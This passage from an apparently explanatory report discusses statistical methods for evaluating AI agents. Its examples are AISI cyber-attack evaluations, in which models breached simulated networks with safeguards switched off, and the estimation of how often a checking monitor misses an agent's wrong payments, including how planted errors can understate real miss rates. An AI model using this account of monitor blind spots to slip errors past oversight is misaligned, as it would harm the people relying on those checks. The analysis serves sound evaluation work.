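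Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however badly the software groups the responses, though bad grouping makes it less precise. This removes the main weakness of the milestone method, because a response that reaches the rare output by an unexpected route still counts at its own weight. They tested the estimate on a model's responses to single prompts. To use it on an agent, an evaluator would also have to copy the agent's files and running programs partway through a run.

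### Steps completed and tasks completed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs agents on whole attacks and reports both how far they get and how often they finish. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

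If each step had the same chance p of success, and a run ended at the first failure, the average number of completed steps would be p + p² + … + p³². An evaluator could then work out p from the average and predict the share of complete runs, p³². The prediction is too high for all three models:

| Model | Average steps completed | Predicted complete runs | Actual complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
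| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 4.6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs per model is a small sample, but the models together finished only four times, and the calculation predicts about nine. A few hard steps probably stop most of the runs. The average is still useful for comparing models that rarely or never finish, as long as nobody converts it into a success rate.

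Weighted scores for partial success have the same limitation. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to one, and rely mainly on the weighted score when the rate of complete success is close to zero. For example, the task of repairing a slow database query gives 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for the repair, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that always fails the tests but does everything else averages 0.80, and so does an agent that completes the whole task in four out of five attempts and achieves nothing in the fifth.

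In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that researchers are generally adding step-level measures because a single pass or fail is less informative on a longer task. They also warn that an agent's training and evaluation can share a bias if both rely on the same idea of progress.

Both of AISI's figures also depend on the budget. AISI stopped the runs at 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), while Mythos Preview was still improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting results over a range of budgets.

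Agents have since improved so much that they now rarely fail some of these tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a much harder network, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had not planted a route into this network, so it would be hard to list in advance the milestones that every successful attack must pass.

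Twelve successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. Lowering that bound to 2 percent would take about 150 successful runs, which would cost roughly $25,000 at the median price Constantin gives.

### Harm that requires an error and a failed safeguard

Suppose an agent prepares a wrong payment in 1 percent of its runs, and a monitor, a second program that checks each payment, misses 1 percent of the wrong ones. A wrong payment then goes out once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who watches 1,000 complete runs has a 90 percent chance of seeing no wrong payment go out, and would need about 30,000 runs without one to bound the rate at one in 10,000.

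The agent's errors and the monitor's misses are each a hundred times as common as the harm, but they may be dependent, so the miss rate has to be measured on the agent's own errors. A sample of 1,000 runs contains about ten. If the monitor catches all ten, its miss rate could still be 26 percent, so the harm rate could be about 0.26 percent. Counting the 1,000 harmless runs without separating the two failures gives a similar upper limit of 0.30 percent. Bounding the miss rate at 1 percent takes about 300 errors, all caught, and the agent needs about 30,000 runs to make that many.

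Planting errors is much faster, because an evaluator can write 300 wrong payments without running the agent. But planted errors may be easier for the monitor to catch. Suppose nine tenths of the agent's errors are typing mistakes, of which the monitor misses one in 1,000. The rest come from misleading invoices, which also mislead the monitor half the time. The monitor's true miss rate is then 5.1 percent. An evaluator who plants only typing mistakes would measure 0.1 percent and underestimate the harm by a factor of about fifty.

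Separate tests add very little if nothing is known about how the agent's and monitor's failures are related. If the agent makes no errors in 1,000 runs and the monitor catches all of 1,000 planted errors, the upper bound on harm is about two in a million, provided the two fail independently. If their failures can be related in any way, the bound is 0.15 percent, the same as after 2,000 complete runs without harm. This is also part of Bishop and Povyakalo's result, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that it applies equally to an agent passing a series of dangerous milestones.

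Nuclear analysts who cannot measure dependence sometimes set a minimum joint human error probability, but an agent's evaluator can collect real errors and see what caused them. The evaluator then plants a few hundred errors of each kind, measures how often the monitor misses them, and weights each miss rate by how often the agent makes that kind of error. This takes fewer runs than waiting for harm, but still more than 1,000, because a small sample of real errors can leave out a kind that the evaluator would then not know to plant. If a tenth of the agent's errors involve a misleading invoice, there is a 35 percent chance that a sample of ten errors, which takes about 1,000 runs to collect, includes none of them. With 50 errors, which take about 5,000 runs, that chance falls to about half a percent.
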